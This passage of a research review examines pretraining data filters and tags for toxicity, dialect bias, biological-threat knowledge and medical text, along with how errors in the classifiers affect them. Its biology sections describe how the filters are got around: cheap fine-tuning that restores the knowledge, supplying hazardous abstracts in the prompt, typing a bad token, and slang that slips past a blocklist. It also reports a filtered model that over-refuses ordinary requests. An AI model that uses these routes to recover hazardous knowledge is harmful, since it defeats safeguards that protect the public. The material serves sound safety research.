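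Perspective API is much less reliable on individual texts, especially those from a model that has already been made less toxic. After the strongest interventions, people judged most of the continuations that it rated as very likely toxic to be harmless. Many were about identity. When the model trained on the most strictly filtered text produced continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% of them contained the word "gay".

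A low base rate also reduces the scorer's precision on a model's output. Suppose a scorer flags 90% of toxic continuations and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of the model's continuations are toxic, the scorer's precision is 91%. If filtering reduces that share to 0.5%, precision falls to 31%, although the scorer has not changed. A developer who keeps lowering the toxicity score from that point is mostly teaching the model to avoid harmless text that the scorer flags.

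The same caution applies to the 0.0011 in Korbak and colleagues' experiment. False positives would make the tagged model look worse than it is, and missed insults would make it look better. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

### Errors on dialect and identity

Toxicity scorers learn part of this behavior from their training data. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, point to two causes. Raters who don't know African-American English may mistake it for rudeness, and many abusive comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat the dialect, or a word such as "Muslim", as a sign of toxicity. Detoxify was trained on the same collection of comments that Xu and colleagues used, though Korbak and colleagues chose a version of Detoxify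 labeled "unbiased".

Welbl and colleagues measured the effect of filtering training data with a scorer that has these biases. Their unfiltered model had nearly the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses as on those about actors, 3.414 against 3.412. Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on the sentences about actresses. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted that text best.

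They found the same pattern with tweets in African-American English and in a variety they call White-Aligned English. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on African-American English (5.53) than on White-Aligned English (4.77), probably because only about 0.07% of the documents in C4 were in African-American English. Filtering widened the gap. When so few documents use a dialect, even a modest number of false positives can remove much of the text a model could learn it from.

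The scorer's results for the filtered model were also misleading. With tweets in African-American English as prompts, the strictest filtered model produced at least one high-scoring continuation 22% of the time, against 14% for tweets in White-Aligned English. Human raters found no such gap. The average share of raters who called a continuation toxic was 0.02 for African-American English prompts and 0.04 for White-Aligned English prompts, a difference well within the margin of error. The sample was small, with 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, and the raters had no instructions on dialect. Still, a developer who trusted the scorer would have concluded that the model was more toxic in response to African-American English, and might have filtered that dialect more strictly.

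Xu and colleagues found similar damage with methods that act after pretraining. They tried further training a GPT-2 model on non-toxic comments, steering its word choices in two ways, and generating ten replies and keeping the least toxic. One steering method raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. At the strongest setting of the other steering method, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English, compared with about three times as high for the original model.

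Human raters also compared continuations. The replies to prompts in African-American English were less fluent and less consistent in style than the replies to other prompts, and the treated models often changed the subject. The experiment shows that the same biased labels cause problems through several mechanisms, but it doesn't show how much damage filtering does, because none of these models had a filtered pretraining corpus.

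Toxicity scorers don't all have the same bias. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared how often three toxicity classifiers removed mentions of people from web text. Perspective API, at a threshold of 0.8, removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions in each of four groups, defined by gender and by Western or postcolonial origin. A classifier used in cleaning Dolma, a large public corpus, removed 0.3% of mentions of men but 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.7% of mentions of postcolonial women. Nobody checked by hand whether the removed sentences were harmless, so part of the difference may reflect real abuse of women. The small gap for Perspective API was also measured at a high threshold, whereas Welbl and colleagues removed all text that scored above a threshold of 0.2 or lower.

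Evidence from more recent corpora agrees with the older studies on dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 public pretraining corpora and found that African-American Language made up as little as 0.007% of the documents. Most of the filters they tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African-American Language.

### The same false positives under a bad token

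Tagging would keep all this text in training, so a tagged model should understand the dialect better than a filtered one. But the scorer would tag much of it with the bad token, and the model would learn to associate people who speak this way with insults. In normal use it might then avoid the dialect, or respond to a user who writes in it as if the conversation had turned hostile.

The size of the effect follows from how often the dialect gets the good token. For a model that learns perfectly,

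p(text | good) = p(text) × p(good | text) / p(good)

Suppose 5% of all sentences get the good token, but only 1% of harmless sentences in the dialect do. In good mode, the model would write these harmless sentences a fifth as often as a model trained without tags. On a 20-token sentence, this raises the loss per token by (ln 5)/20, or about 0.08. A researcher could easily overlook an increase that small next to a loss of 5.5, and so miss the drop in dialect use.

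A perfectly trained filtered model would have the same problem, since the formula depends only on which sentences pass the filter. Real filtered models also learn the dialect badly because they are trained on few examples of it. Welbl and colleagues prove a related result about filters on a model's output. Even a classifier that rejects every mention of an actress may barely affect the loss, so a small difference in loss does not prove that a model treats groups equally.

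Researchers have measured the harm from filtering but have only predicted the harm from tagging. Xu and colleagues expected models trained with control tokens to show the same biases, but they didn't train any. Korbak and colleagues cite filtering's damage to minority dialects as a reason to keep all the text, but they didn't measure how their tagged models handled those dialects. Testing this would require a tagged model, harmless prompts in several dialects, and human raters to judge the model's replies when it is given the good token.

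### Written labels and an untagged middle

A developer can put the bad label on fewer harmless texts by leaving doubtful cases unlabeled. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, using labels in ordinary language. They cut the corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API. Samples that scored at least 0.5 usually got a sentence such as "This is a toxic post", and those below 0.1 usually got the non-toxic equivalent. Samples in between got no label. Overall, 3.7% of the samples were labeled toxic, 31% were labeled non-toxic and 65% were unlabeled.

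Under Korbak and colleagues' toxicity threshold, most of that middle group would have received the bad token. Here, a harmless text that scores 0.3 because it contains an identity term loses the non-toxic label but isn't grouped with insults. This should limit the damage from moderate false positives, but not from those that score above 0.5.

For models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, training with these labels and starting the prompt with the non-toxic one reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 by about 61% relative to ordinary training. A filter that replaced samples scoring above 0.5 with non-toxic ones reduced it by only 17%. With 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5% with the labels and 19.6% with the filter. The labels did not noticeably hurt performance on standard language tasks.

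These figures overstate the advantage of labels over filtering. The filtered model trained on everything up to a score of 0.5, while the non-toxic label appeared only on text below 0.1. Prabhumoye and colleagues also tried filters at 0.4 and 0.35, which did better but still fell short of the labels. They didn't go lower because they would have struggled to find enough non-toxic text to replace what they removed. Welbl and colleagues' filter at 0.1 had reduced the corresponding rate by about 55% on non-toxic prompts and 36% on toxic ones. The comparison is rough because the models and corpora differ, but it suggests that much of the gap between labels and filtering comes from the threshold.

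They also tested whether labeling each text with its toxicity helps a model. In a second scheme, they wrote "toxicity: 0.5" before high-scoring samples and "toxicity: 0.1" before low-scoring ones. This reduced the chance of a toxic continuation by 36% in their smallest model. Writing the actual score to two decimal places reduced it by only 7%.

The exact scores didn't help, even though they preserve the scorer's uncertainty about borderline texts. Perhaps each exact score appears too rarely for a small model to learn what it means, while the two fixed values each appear often. The experiment covers only one model size and one amount of data, so larger models might make better use of the exact scores.

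Prabhumoye and colleagues' evaluation has the same problem as the earlier work, because Perspective API both supplied the labels and scored the output. They defend this by citing a correlation of 0.97 between its scores and human ratings. That correlation could hold even if many of the highest-scoring continuations are harmless, as Welbl and colleagues found, as long as few continuations get such high scores. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer's bias against marginalized groups could affect their method, but they don't test for it.

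### Toxic text that makes later control easier

Treating toxic text in the unflagged stream purely as a failure, as we have so far, may be too simple for a model that will get further safety training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the training data.

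As expected, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan data rose to 20%, but they also became easier to control. Li and colleagues identified patterns of activity inside each model that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then shifted that activity away from toxicity as the model wrote. The table shows average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, using web prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

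| | **C4 only** | **With 10% 4chan** |
|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| **Weak steering** | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| **Strong steering** | 13.3 | 7.1 |

With weak steering, the loss on ordinary text was almost the same for both models, 2.63 and 2.65. Strong steering raised it more for the model that had seen 4chan, to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other. The effect also appeared after a common form of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model with 10% 4chan then scored 13.0 and the C4 model 29.7. The benefit of steering began to shrink above 10% 4chan.

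Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. If a model rarely sees toxic text, it may represent toxicity with the same internal features as unrelated things, so suppressing toxicity disturbs them too. With more examples, it can represent toxicity more separately. They support this with the finding that simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity could identify toxic text slightly better when the models had been trained on 4chan. The explanation may not apply to factual knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text token by token made later refusal training easier. They note that a model trained without toxic documents has still seen the words of an insult in harmless contexts.

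The experiment doesn't show that a filter's mistakes are helpful. Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text, not the accuracy of the labels, and 10% is far more than a good filter would miss. The added text also came from a single forum with a recognizable style, whereas the documents a real filter misses are likely to be subtle insults, which are hardest for scorers to detect. The results again rely on scores from Perspective API.

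Tagging might offer the same benefit with less risk, because the model would still see plenty of toxic text but learn to associate it with the bad token. Li and colleagues compared their models with Prabhumoye and colleagues' labels and reported better results from 4chan data with weak steering. However, they describe the numerical labels as containing the actual toxicity score, and that version had worked poorly in the original study. They didn't steer a model trained with labels, so it is unclear whether combining the two methods would reduce toxicity further.

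## A filter for biological-threat knowledge and what it let through

The experiments on toxicity, personal data and code style were about what a model writes, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to train models that lacked knowledge of biological threats. They used the virology and laboratory methods that WMDP-Bio covers as a less sensitive stand-in for truly dangerous material. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens.

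### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues compiled the blocklist, which has 6,178 terms. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had labeled as hazardous, and then to check each term for relevance to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labeled papers were in hazardous ones. The list includes "filoviruses", the family Ebola belongs to, but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

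A document with two or more listed terms can go on to ModernBERT-Large, a small classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled documents. It reads long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, an estimated probability of only about 1%.

The strong filter deletes every document the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining, which accounts for 500 billion of the 550 billion tokens. It uses the classifier only in midtraining, where it keeps flagged documents that the classifier clears, and so removed only 4.96% of midtraining documents.

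Many of the deleted documents had nothing to do with biological threats. Random samples of what the weak filter removed in midtraining, after both stages, included a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a news report on oil prices, and a question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues accepted these errors because they wanted to miss as few relevant documents as possible. They write that deleting nearly a tenth of the data did so little damage that they came to see filtering too little as the more common problem.

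### What the 98% recall measures

*Beyond Data Filtering* reports that O'Brien and colleagues' hazardous biology classifier had 44% precision and 98% recall, and that over 8% of the training data was removed. These figures appear in the original paper, but they describe the blocklist, not ModernBERT. O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets of labeled documents.

| **Test documents** | **Precision** | **Recall** |
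|---|---|---|
| **Scientific papers and rewritten papers** | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| **The same, plus web documents labeled by Llama** | 44.02% | 98.21% |

All the web documents in the test came from a sample that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Counting all 1,027 hazardous web documents as caught and all 6,637 harmless ones as false alarms reproduces both changes in the table. The 98% recall is therefore evidence only about how well the blocklist catches hazardous papers.

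The same sample gives a better idea of the blocklist's precision on web text. Llama labeled 8,538 of about 75,000 flagged web documents as hazardous, or 11%, although it was instructed to count borderline cases as hazardous. If the sample is representative, the blocklist removed about 34.5 million pretraining documents, of which about 4 million were hazardous. If its recall on web text is also 98%, then about 1% of the corpus was hazardous, the false positive rate was about 7.5%, and about 80,000 hazardous documents stayed in. The filter would then be very close to the invented classifier with the lowered threshold.

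The accuracy of the 80,000 figure depends on the assumed recall. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' errors on the training data, because labeling enough of it would have been too much work.

### How a hazardous document gets through

Suppose a retired technician describes a hazardous procedure on a podcast, calling the organism "the bug" and the growth medium "the usual broth". If the transcript contains only one listed term, the filter keeps it without further checks. A document could also pass because it uses names newer than the labeled papers, or because it describes the procedure in ordinary biology terms, which the 40% rule tends to keep off the list.

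O'Brien and colleagues knew that papers were a narrow sample and that the same knowledge could appear in lectures, news articles or exams. They had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers in these forms, and the rewrites make up about two thirds of the hazardous test documents. But they instructed the model to keep all the technical terminology in the lectures and articles. A word list should find those rewrites nearly as easily as the papers, so they give little evidence about how the filter would handle the podcast.

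The classifier can't correct these misses, because it only runs on documents that the blocklist has flagged, and it can add misses of its own. If the blocklist catches 98% of hazardous documents and the classifier catches 95% of those (an invented figure), the two stages together catch 93%. The classifier might clear a hazardous document if Llama mislabeled similar ones in the training data, or if the document isn't in English, because the classifier was trained only on English text. With a threshold near 1%, though, it clears a document only if every chunk scores as very likely harmless.

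O'Brien and colleagues also released a model whose classifier used a threshold of 0.5. That filter used both stages throughout and removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. It probably missed far more documents than the other versions, so its model would be the most informative about the harm from missed documents, but the researchers left it out of their comparison of filters.

### What the filtered models still knew

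The first two columns of results show accuracy on the two corrected versions of WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. The last column averages the scores on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading.

| **Filter** | **Options visible** | **Options hidden** | **MMLU** | **General average** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| **Strong** | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
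| **Weak** | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| **Both stages throughout** | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering did little damage to general abilities. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, guessing the last word of a passage, so it is probably not a real benefit. The differences between the filters on WMDP-Bio are too small to rank them, since each version of the test has only about a thousand questions.

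With the options hidden, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing, so the missed documents had not taught them enough to answer these questions. With the options visible, the models kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. That could come from missed documents, knowledge of ordinary biology, or clues in the wording of the options. One experiment points to the clues, because altering the models' internal activity to bring out correct answers worked surprisingly well with visible options but not with hidden ones.

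O'Brien and colleagues infer from the near-chance scores that recall was high enough, but this inference is weakened because the test is not independent of the filter. The blocklist terms came from WMDP's collection of hazardous papers, which includes papers that experts used to write the exam questions. If that collection omits a hazardous subject, the filter may have let through everything about it, and no exam question would reveal this. Grading a model's toxicity with the classifier that filtered its data has the same problem.

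The models were also small and briefly trained. O'Brien and colleagues stopped when the model trained on unfiltered text passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and a larger model might learn more from the same documents that the filter missed. Measuring the effect of missed documents would require changing their number while keeping everything else fixed, as later experiments did with flipped labels in medical text and Spanish stories in an English corpus.

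### Ten thousand steps of further training

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's 24,453 hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, to try to teach them what they had missed. Every model improved, but the filtered ones still scored lower than the unfiltered one. For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous topics. It failed after a small fraction of that training.

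Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text is a milder test that gives better evidence about the missed documents. It also undid circuit breaking, and since such text teaches almost no hazardous biology, the knowledge must already have been in the model. The filtered models' scores did not change. If the missed documents had left much hidden knowledge in those models, this training might have brought some of it out.

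Other studies give very different figures for how much training it takes to undo a filter. Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of their corpus that ranked highest for medical content, and their billion-parameter model needed about 0.1 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a much smaller model trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles needed 85 million tokens to recover its performance on biology. The tests probably explain part of the gap, because a model can lower its loss by picking up the style and common words of medical papers, whereas an exam requires facts. Glarou and Jaggi also optimized their fine-tuning for speed, so their figure depends on the attack as well as the test.

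*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether a filter with no misses would hold up much longer against fine-tuning. The models in the study predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words, and the researchers removed viral proteins from the training data using labels in a biological database. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, so few viral proteins can have been missed. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance, and the computing cost at most about $80, even for a model with 3 billion parameters. The result may not carry over to text, but it suggests that better recall would do little to stop an attacker who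 has the right data.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100, again assuming that the attacker has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that 10,000 steps is not many and expected the data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

### The answer in the prompt

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of hazardous biology papers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a difficult question about each. A filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstract, but it did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

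This limits how much the classifier's errors can matter. A model with a search tool can look up the documents the filter caught as well as those it missed, so even perfect recall would not prevent this. Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with the questions.

The researchers played this weakness down in 2025, arguing that anyone with a search tool could read the same pages without a model. The lead author, O'Brien, has since changed his mind. In a LessWrong post, he worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering (O'Brien, 2026). He points out that AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him a great deal, even though he knows how to code. By the same reasoning, a model could help someone who already has the relevant papers.

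### Anthropic's more cautious filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the Anthropic study whose classifiers for weapons information had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96. The researchers had no labeled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. For the harmful documents, a version of the model without refusal training answered WMDP questions. The harmless documents were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The researchers measured the F1 scores on these generated documents.

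The classifier that scored 0.96 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions. The cheaper classifier, a small fine-tuned model, did the filtering. When Chen and colleagues added Claude as a second step, the filter worked less well, and the resulting model did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that Claude's higher F1 score didn't lead to better filtering because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents Claude wrote for the test.

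The researchers trained models at a range of thresholds and chose 0.939. At that threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and natural science did not fall significantly. Stricter filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the knowledge being filtered out.

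O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed somewhat more, between 42% and 46% of the lead on the full WMDP-Bio test. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different models and subjects, and Anthropic's unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. Still, the two teams seem to have made opposite trade-offs between precision and recall. Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged text and found that they were about weapons, which suggests high precision. A filter that flags only clear cases will usually miss more, so missed documents plausibly account for part of the remaining two thirds of the lead, but how much can't be determined from the study.

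### The same flags as tags

A developer could instead keep every document that O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flags and put a bad token before each one. The model would then train on the roughly 4 million hazardous documents that the filter deletes, so it would no longer lack the knowledge in them. Anyone with the weights could type the bad token into the prompt, without any fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues reject conditional training for a similar reason.

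The effect on behavioral control is harder to judge. About nine in ten of the web documents with the bad token would be harmless, many of them about medicine, public health or the pandemic. The model would therefore learn to associate the token with something like "biomedical" more than "hazardous". The blocklist also flagged about 53% of the harmless papers and rewrites in the test set, which were mostly ordinary biology. After the good token, a model that learned perfectly would therefore write such text about half as often as a model trained without tags. It would still have plenty of biology to draw on, but it might be less likely to discuss vaccines or immunology in detail.

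A fine-tuning experiment suggests that marking unwanted text can still work when many of the marked examples are harmless. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), about a quarter of the training examples showed an unwanted trait, and these were preceded by a special instruction meant to become associated with the trait. With correct labels, the trait still appeared in about 22% of answers to prompts that did not call for it. Leaving the instruction off 5% of the unwanted examples raised this to 30%, and leaving it off half of them raised it to 59%. Adding the instruction to half of the harmless examples changed comparatively little, although 60% of the marked examples were then harmless, close to the 56% in O'Brien and colleagues' test set. Missed examples may therefore matter more than false alarms for tagging too. But the experiment spread its false alarms over the harmless examples, whereas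 a blocklist concentrates them on biology and medicine, where they could do more damage.

The two stages could also be used to leave doubtful documents untagged, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did with toxicity. Documents that the blocklist passes could get the good token, those that both stages flag could get the bad token, and those that the blocklist flags but the classifier clears could get neither. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the bad token would go on 0.94% of pretraining documents, and about 7.5% would have no token. The oil report might then avoid the bad token, but the podcast would still get the good one.

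Developers could also confine what a model learns from flagged text to a part they can remove. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that adds a separate group of neurons for each hazardous subject and lets only that group learn from text on the subject. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting the group worked about as well as filtering, and keeping it preserved the knowledge for trusted users. Those neurons would also learn from immunology text flagged by mistake, so a virology laboratory with the full model would keep that knowledge, but everyone else would lose it, as they would with a filter.

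## A filter for medical text with labels flipped on purpose

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of classifier errors more directly than O'Brien and colleagues did, by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random before training. They used medical text partly because fairly small models learn enough medicine for a filter's effect to show.

### Medicine as the target and biology next door

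The models have between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The filter targets clinical knowledge, such as symptoms, treatments, drugs and human physiology, and the models should keep the rest of biology, the subject closest to it. The boundary is partly conventional. Virology counts as medical, for example, but epidemiology and psychiatry don't.

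Rathi and Radford labeled single tokens using the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. Other researchers had already broken that activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to some kind of text. Rathi and Radford picked 600 medical features and labeled a token medical if at least two of them responded strongly to it. A token next to a medical one needed only a weak response from a single feature, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count as medical, not just "catheter".

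Running Gemma over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they trained a smaller classifier on these labels. It combines two language models of 224 million parameters, one reading forwards and one backwards, so that it can use the words on both sides of a term such as "virus" to tell whether it refers to medicine or computer security. Its F1 score on web text was 0.894. A version that judges whole documents scored 0.941.

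The document classifier's reference labels treat each document as entirely medical or entirely non-medical, so its higher score doesn't make it a better filter. Only half the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical by the token labels, and about 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. A document filter that matched its reference labels perfectly would still delete a lot of non-medical text and leave many medical sentences in place.

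The token filter came in the two versions described earlier, loss masking and removal, which also hides the flagged tokens from the model.

### What a slowdown of 7,000 means

Rathi and Radford express a filter's effect as a compute slowdown. They measure the filtered model's loss on medical text, estimate how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss, and compare the two:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

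For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

In these experiments, training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of that number. A 30-fold slowdown therefore makes a model with 1.8 billion parameters about as good at predicting medical text as one with 330 million trained on unfiltered text. A 7,000-fold slowdown makes it about as good as an unfiltered-text model with 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series is larger than that, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending the trend line beyond the measured range.

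All the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, but their written answers differed more. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model correctly linked botulism to contaminated food but also listed Salmonella among the causes.

### Flipping labels at random

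For the noise experiment, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best classifier and flipped each one with probability r, in either direction. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. The classifier already disagreed with 11% of the reference labels, so its accuracy a was 0.89. After the flipping, a label is right either if the classifier was right and the label stayed as it was, or if the classifier was wrong and the flip happened to correct it. The error rate is therefore

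1 − a(1−r) − r(1−a)

With no flips this gives 11%. Flipping 5% of the labels raises it to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%.

As the error rate rose, the slowdown fell along a power law. Near 11%, a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective, while at high error rates further increases made little difference. Since 11% was the lowest rate available, the experiment doesn't show how much better a nearly perfect classifier would do.

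Symmetric flips cause both misses and false alarms. Suppose the classifier flags 200 of every 1,000 tokens. Flipping 10% of the labels releases 20 flagged tokens into training and wrongly deletes 80 others. The 20 released tokens almost certainly cause the damage to the filter, even though false alarms are four times as common as misses. Deleting harmless text doesn't teach a model medicine and should, if anything, make it slightly worse at the subject.

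A chess experiment supports this. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models to predict the next move of a game. They masked the loss on moves made in check, when the player's king is under attack, except for a fraction f that stayed in training. They varied f, which corresponds to the miss rate of a filter with no false alarms. When they kept 10% of these moves, the models learned to play in check considerably later. Masking an equal share of random moves instead, which is like making only false alarms, caused no delay.

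They also derived a formula for how much a leak teaches. Among models that are equally good at the rest of the game, the odds that a model gives to a legal reply are

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where odds(1) belongs to a model trained on all the moves in check and odds(0) to one trained on none. In their better models, odds(0) was about 1.5% of odds(1), which gives these results:

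| **Share of target moves left in training** | **Odds of a legal reply, relative to full training** |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 31% |

The odds rise linearly, but loss is logarithmic, so it depends on the ratio by which the odds change. The first 3% triples the odds, while going from 30% to 33% raises them by only a tenth. This would produce the same pattern seen with the flipped medical labels.

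The formula also implies that a given leak matters more in a better model. Weaker chess models got a larger share of the skill from the rest of the game. Their odds(0) was about 13% of odds(1), so a 3% leak would have raised their odds by only about a fifth. Marosi and Antal found that the formula predicted results closely for chess and fairly well for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter language model. For other skills, the formula needed extra fitted parameters.

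Misses also made the skill easier to restore. Small chess models whose training data kept 3% of the moves in check needed a quarter as much further training to master the skill as models whose data kept none.

### Errors that cluster

Real classifiers don't make mistakes at random. Rathi and Radford describe their token labels as "noisy in systematic ways". If few of the 600 features respond to some branch of medicine, the classifier will learn to miss much of that branch. The loss measurements could easily fail to show this, because the researchers used the same labeling method to cut non-medical tokens from the test articles, so the exams are a more independent check.

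Filters for offensive text make strongly clustered errors. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four such filters over web text and examined 72,659 sentences that at least one had flagged. Among these sentences, a list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people, 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and 99% of those that mentioned Central Americans. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, although the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The filters' misses also had a pattern. For example, sentences containing private information, which none of the four was built to detect, often got through.

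Clustered errors can also raise the average loss on medical text, which makes the filter look better. Suppose that medicine consists of 20 equally large subjects, that the chess formula holds for each separately, and that the filter misses 5% of medical text. If the misses are spread evenly, the model's odds on every subject are about 6% of the unfiltered model's. If they are all on one subject, the odds are 100% of the unfiltered model's there and 1.5% on the other 19. The average loss is higher in the second case, even though the filter has removed none of the text on one subject. Random flips may therefore exaggerate the average damage that real errors do, and they don't measure the damage on the worst-affected subject, which matters more to a developer who wants the knowledge to be absent.

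In a second experiment with more natural errors, Rathi and Radford filtered the corpus with each of their earlier, weaker classifiers, the lowest of which had an F1 score of 0.81. They set every classifier to flag exactly 20% of tokens, so that only the quality of the labels differed. As in the first experiment, better classifiers made better filters.

Training a classifier on noisy labels can correct some of the errors before filtering begins. A large token classifier trained on labels from a much smaller and less accurate one was more accurate than its teacher, but a document classifier trained in the same way was worse than its teacher. The token classifier may have an advantage because each document gives it hundreds of labels, whose errors can partly cancel out.

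### A lower threshold and a larger model

A developer who can't improve the classifier can still lower its threshold. In the calculated example with a million documents, this cut missed documents from 500 to 100, while the share of harmless text kept for training fell only from 98% to 92%. A larger model learns more from each document, so it can make up for losing a little harmless text more easily than for losing nearly all the target text.

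Rathi and Radford tested this by training models of up to 521 million parameters with loss masking at a range of thresholds. As the models grew, the stricter filters came closer to the ideal of high loss on medicine and low loss on everything else. But at any size, stricter filtering made the models worse at the subjects they were supposed to keep.

Glarou and Jaggi also gave up precision for higher recall, using a weaker classifier whose best F1 score was 0.78. The threshold with that score would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. They instead removed the highest-scoring 20% of the text, which raised recall to 99% but lowered precision to 45%, so more than half of the documents they removed were not medical. In their billion-parameter model, the loss on correct answers to exam questions rose by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and only 0.03 for other subjects. The false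 positives had little effect on general ability, but they made the model worse at biology.

Other research suggests that filtering does more harm when a developer is short of text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. Given enough passes over the data, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text, even though much of that text was junk by the usual standards. These were quality filters, and even the mildest removed about half the text, far more than a medical filter would. Still, the result suggests that extra compute can't always make up for deleted documents.

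Lowering the threshold suits filtering better than tagging. A false positive in filtering removes one harmless document, and a larger model can often learn the same thing from another. If that document is tagged instead, the model learns to associate harmless biology with the bad token. A larger model would learn that association more faithfully, so scaling up would not correct the mistake.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

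A model without medical knowledge may still answer medical questions, as the botulism example shows, but a developer would usually prefer it to decline. A model plausibly has to know a subject to recognize questions about it. Work on toxic text suggests this, since models that have seen less of it are worse at identifying it.

After training their largest models to chat, Rathi and Radford trained them to refuse common health questions but answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model generalized badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

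Their explanation is that a model never trained on medical tokens can easily refuse medical questions, because it only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Refusing insults is harder because they are made of familiar words. The document filter may have done badly for a similar reason. It leaves medical words in documents on other subjects, so a health question is neither familiar nor entirely new to the model.

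If this is right, classifier errors would also affect refusals. Medical text that the classifier missed would make medical questions look more familiar to the model, and biology text that it wrongly flagged would make harmless biology questions look suspicious. The experiment doesn't test the second effect, because the ordinary requests came from a general collection with few questions close to medicine.

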